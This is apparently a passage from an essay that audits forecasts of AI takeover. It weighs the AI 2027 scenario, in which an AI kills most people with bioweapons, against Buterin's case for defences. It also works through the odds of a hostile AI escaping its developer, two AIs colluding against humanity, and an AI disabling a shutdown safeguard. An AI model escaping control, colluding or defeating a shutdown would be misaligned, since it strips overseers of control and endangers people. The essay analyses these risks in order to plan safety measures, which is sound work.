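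Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use physics to support part of this. In a chaotic system, a tiny measurement error grows exponentially, which is why detailed weather forecasts are useless after about ten days. If an error doubles every two days, say, then each thousandfold improvement in precision adds only about 20 days of useful forecasts, and more intelligence can't make up for this. Heninger and Johnson suspect that some human behaviour is unpredictable for the same reason, which might make people harder to manipulate, though they acknowledge nobody knows how far chaos affects the brain as a whole.

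Commenters replied that one can often control what one can't predict. People build roofs without knowing next month's weather, and a good pinball player keeps the ball within reach of the flippers and away from the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic. This reply is strong, but it requires the AI to keep observing and correcting. One commenter noted that defenders who can also observe and correct quickly may cancel a much cleverer attacker's efforts, and that a person might escape an AI's influence by going on a nature retreat.

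Hoel's argument depends most on the AI's starting position. He compares the AI to a StarCraft player with a single worker on a map covered with human bases. One of his readers thought people would more likely hand over control voluntarily because the AI made better decisions. Another pointed out that Alexander and Genghis Khan started with armies or noble birth, and doubted that an AI would want to take such risks when it could find a safe niche. An AI also might not act alone, since its makers can run many copies of it, and OpenAI's agents worked together in the Hugging Face incident.

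The usual defence of the forecast is that we can expect to lose to a stronger player without knowing which moves she will make. This is true. For example, we can expect a chess player rated 400 points above her opponent to score about 91% of the available points, even if we can't predict any of her moves. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superintelligence, predicts that strong AIs will fall well outside the human range of ability. One reason it gives is that developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, while human brains can't grow like that.

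A chess rating can predict who will win without predicting the moves, so critics who demand a detailed plan of how the AI would win are asking for too much. But that prediction holds only when both sides start with the same pieces, not when the stronger player has only pawns. A forecaster therefore owes critics some reason to think that the AI will be stronger at this particular contest and that its starting position won't be hopeless. People can influence the starting position, since they decide how many copies of the AI to run and what to connect them to.

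### Defenders who stand still

A forecaster can also decide the result by improving only one side's capabilities. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has one ending in which an AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030. The AI secretly infects people in major cities with a dozen biological weapons, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the attacker gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029.

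Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks a world with such technology would have much better protection against disease. He estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. These multiply to 18, and he expects a total reduction of perhaps 10 to 20 times. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters.

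His figures leave little margin. He says reductions of this size would stop even measles, which one infected person typically passes to 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 leaves at most one new infection per case, so an outbreak would stop growing. Dividing by 10, the lower end of his range, leaves 1.2 to 1.8, and measles would still spread. The warnings would also have to recognise a disease designed to go unnoticed. If they failed, their factor of 3 would be lost, reducing the 18 to 6, and each person with measles would infect two or three others.

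Buterin's argument doesn't require the defenders to win outright, because a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a comfortable position. If that position is worth 80 to the AI, complete control is worth 100 and a failed attack leaves it with nothing, it should attack only if it has more than an 80% chance of success. Deterrence is much weaker if the AI expects its developers to shut it down soon, because its current position might then be worth only 10, and it should attack if it has more than a 10% chance of success.

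He names three conditions for his defences to work. Some physical security must be independent of Consensus-1, and Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every other defence at once or to persuade people not to bother defending themselves. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, depending on choices governments have yet to make. He is more hopeful about the other two, partly because he expects software developers with advanced AI to find nearly all serious flaws before release. Schneier makes a similar long-term prediction but expects a dangerous period first.

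The best reply is that the second-strongest AI may not side with humanity. Arbital warns against relying on AIs to restrain one another. It cites mathematical work on how two programs could cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Two superintelligences might reach a similar bargain at humanity's expense. This possibility is a reason to doubt Buterin's defences, but it also needs support, since the AIs would have to want such a deal and be able to trust each other.

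Buterin calls his own arguments speculative and says the same of *AI 2027*, but his objection still has practical consequences. If nobody can resist the leading AI, the best plan may be to make sure a well-intentioned company builds it first. But if people can resist it as long as rivals stay close behind, helping one company get far ahead may make everyone less safe.

### Five steps and three routes

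A forecast of catastrophe can depend heavily on how much power it grants the AI. Suppose a hostile AI has to escape its developer's control, avoid detection, obtain money and computers, build a weapon and survive the response. If it has an 80% chance at each step (an invented figure), given that it has completed the earlier ones, its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the forecast assumes the AI is all-powerful, that chance becomes 100%.

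A real attacker may have more than one route, so a forecaster can object that 0.33 is too low. With three independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.33)³, or about 0.70. But the routes may share obstacles, such as escaping from the developer and avoiding detection, that the AI has to get past whichever route it takes.

| What the AI can do | Chance of success |
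|---|---|
| One route, five steps at 0.8 each | 0.33 |
| Three routes that share the first four steps | 0.41 |
| Three routes that share the first two steps | 0.57 |
| Three independent routes | 0.70 |
| Anything at all | 1 |

Uncertainty about the AI's power can also make the steps correlated. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be a strong version that is certain to succeed at every step or a weak one that succeeds at each with probability 0.6. The average for any single step is still 0.8, but the chance of completing all five rises from 0.33 to 0.54, because the strong version always succeeds. An AI that has completed the first four steps is probably the strong version, so using 0.8 for the fifth would underestimate it.

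Long lists of steps can mislead in other ways. If the forecaster's opponent splits the same story into ten steps and gives each 0.8, the result falls to 0.11, although nothing about the AI has changed. Arbital's *Flag the load-bearing premises* warns about this "multiple-stage fallacy" and notes that the opposite conclusion has load-bearing premises too. If humanity survives only by noticing the danger, agreeing on a response and managing three other things, at 0.8 each, its chance of survival is 0.33. But the AI either succeeds or fails, so its chance of success and humanity's chance of survival must add up to 1, and they can't both be 0.33.

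None of these figures includes the chance that the AI wants to do harm. If that chance is 10%, the overall risk is 3.3% with one route, 7% with three independent routes and 10% with an almighty AI. Making the AI almighty settles every question about its abilities, so the forecast then depends only on its motive, which Aaronson and Barnett and colleagues would still dispute.

### How to audit a scenario or a safety plan

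The same procedure works for a story about disaster and for a plan to prevent one.

1. State the conclusion and list everything it assumes, in neutral terms that somebody could check. Include assumptions about what the defenders do.
2. Imagine each assumption to be false, and mark it as load-bearing if the conclusion would change.
3. Vary the attacker's power from that of existing systems to no limit at all, first with the defenders as they are and then with better ones.
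4. Find the point at which the verdict changes, and ask what evidence there is about which side of it a real attacker will be on.

A company might plan to run a new AI on a sealed network, with an employee on call who can switch it off within an hour of an alert. The plan assumes that the AI sets off an alert when it begins to break out, that the employee responds, and that an hour is soon enough. The fastest successful attack on AISI's Zero Energy network took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If breaking out took that long, the employee could stop it. An AI more than 5.3 times as fast would finish within the hour, so the plan can fail even against an AI that is far from all-powerful.

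The company could measure how fast its models are and repeat the measurement with each new one. Or it could make the AI suspend itself until somebody approves its next step, which removes the assumption about speed. The company would have to audit that version too, because it fails if the AI is both able and motivated to disable the suspension. The company would therefore next have to look for evidence about the AI's motives.

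For the ending of *AI 2027*, the audit should vary how far Consensus-1 is ahead of its strongest rival. If the rival is close behind and helps the defenders, the attack may well fail in part, as Buterin argues. If Consensus-1 is years ahead, or the rival joins it, the attack is much more plausible. The two sides could then argue about the likely size of that lead and whether the rival would help, rather than whether a superintelligence could do anything it liked.
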